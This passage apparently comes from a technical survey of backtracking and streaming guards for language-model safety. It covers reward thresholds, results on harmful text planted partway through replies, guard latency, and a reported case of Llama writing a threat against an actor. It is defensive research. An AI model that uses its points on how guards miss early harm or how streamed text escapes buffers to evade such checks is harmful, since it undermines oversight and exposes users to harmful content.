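As in S²R, a successful correction earns no more reward than a good first attempt. Unlike the preference pairs for [RESET], the rewards also penalize every needless backtrack, even if it leads to another safe reply.

The rewards also determine how certain the model should be before it backtracks. Suppose the last passage is a violation with probability v, a correction succeeds with probability c, and the rest of the reply is safe. The expected rewards are

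backtrack: v[c − 0.2(1 − c)] − 0.5(1 − v)

continue: (1 − v) − v

Backtracking has the higher expected reward when v is above 1.5 ÷ (2.3 + 1.2c). If 90% of corrections succeed, the threshold is about 44%. If none succeed, it rises to 65%, but stays below 100% because even a failed correction is penalized less than ignoring a violation.

### Planted violations and the model's own

The next table shows how often five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, gave harmful replies. In one test they answered harmful requests from scratch, and in the other the researchers inserted harmful text partway through a reply.

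| Training | Reply from scratch | Planted harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| RL without backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| SFT on injected violations | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| SFT, then RL with backtracking | 1–2% | 3–7% |

SFT on injected violations was enough to handle planted text, and RL did not improve on this. But the models still gave harmful replies to 14–17% of harmful requests, and RL on their own outputs reduced this to 1–2%. This fits the earlier finding that practice on injected errors does not fully prepare a model for its own.

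RL can also make a model less likely to write a violation in the first place. To measure how much backtracking contributed, Sel and colleagues blocked the backtrack tokens in a trained model. The rate of harmful replies rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the instruction-tuned model. About 17 of the 23 points of improvement therefore came from backtracking, and about 6 from fewer violations. Blocking the tokens only in the middle of replies raised the rate to 7%, so mid-reply corrections also contributed.

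A test like this would have helped separate correction from better first choices in the iGSM experiments. However, the split may partly reflect the reward, which does little to discourage violations that the model can reliably correct. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes both effects in a model trained to recover from unsafe reasoning. The model recovers partway through one example and never starts reasoning unsafely in another, but single examples cannot show which effect is larger.

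The method needs a critic during training, but the critic apparently does not have to be nearly perfect. The main critic judged about 98% of 100 hand-made examples correctly. Models trained with a critic that was right 82% of the time still gave harmful replies to only 2–4% of harmful requests. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within 0.3 points of the instruction-tuned models' scores. The main results do not include a rate of needless backtracks, in which the models remove harmless text.

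### Text that has already reached the user

Chat services usually stream a reply to the user while the model is still writing it, so a backtrack token may remove unsafe text from the screen only after the user has read it. To prevent this, the software has to hold back some of the text in a buffer. If it holds back 40 tokens and the model recognizes a violation 60 tokens after it began, the user has already received the first 20 tokens of the violation. At 50 tokens per second, a 40-token buffer also delays the reply by 0.8 seconds.

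To handle streaming, Sel and colleagues suggest a small buffer, which works only if the model detects violations quickly. Streaming is a bigger problem for [RESET], because a late reset withdraws the whole reply.

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests a 40-token buffer with a separate guard model that checks the text every 20 tokens. When the guard finds a problem, the program deletes the buffered tokens from the reply and the model's context. The model then writes a short self-criticism in their place and continues. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method reduced harmful replies from 12.3% to 4.5%. Users waited for 57 tokens on average, 40 of them at the start and the rest during corrections.

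*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guard that checks each sentence while the model writes the next one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. Across five benchmarks, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones.

Their comparison with other guards shows that unsafe replies can be much harder to recognize early than when complete. On a benchmark of replies that include reasoning, GPT-5.5 flagged 19% of the unsafe replies within one sentence, 31% within two and 89% within six. Given complete replies, it scored 95.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms. Some of this delay is unavoidable because a reply's first sentences may contain nothing harmful, but the software has to hold back more text when a guard needs more to recognize harm.

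Other systems try to act before harm appears. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a guard that estimates from a partial reply how harmful its likely continuations would be. *SafeRI* (2026) trains a vision-language model to stop just before the first clearly risky word and write a phrase such as "I should stop here". Its detector affects only the tokens that follow, so it cannot undo a word the model has already chosen.

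Some deployed services stop the reply. Anthropic's documentation for Claude describes refusals that end a stream after part of the text has been sent. Developers must then remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the conversation, because Claude will otherwise keep refusing. With [RESET], by contrast, the rejected text stays in the context and the model continues in the same output.

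### Harm that the model does not recognize

A backtrack token doesn't help when the model fails to recognize that its text is harmful. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, Llama wrote a message threatening to ruin an actor's career and never reset. A separate guard might catch this, but a model that relies on its own token has to recognize the harm with the same weights that produced it. In all three studies of these tokens, the trained models resisted deliberate attempts to elicit harmful text better than their baselines, but Zhang and colleagues consider their own models far from robust enough.

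Zhang and colleagues also expect mistakes to be harder to recognize outside safety. A threat is often obvious once written, but a false fact or a faulty calculation step can look just like a correct one.
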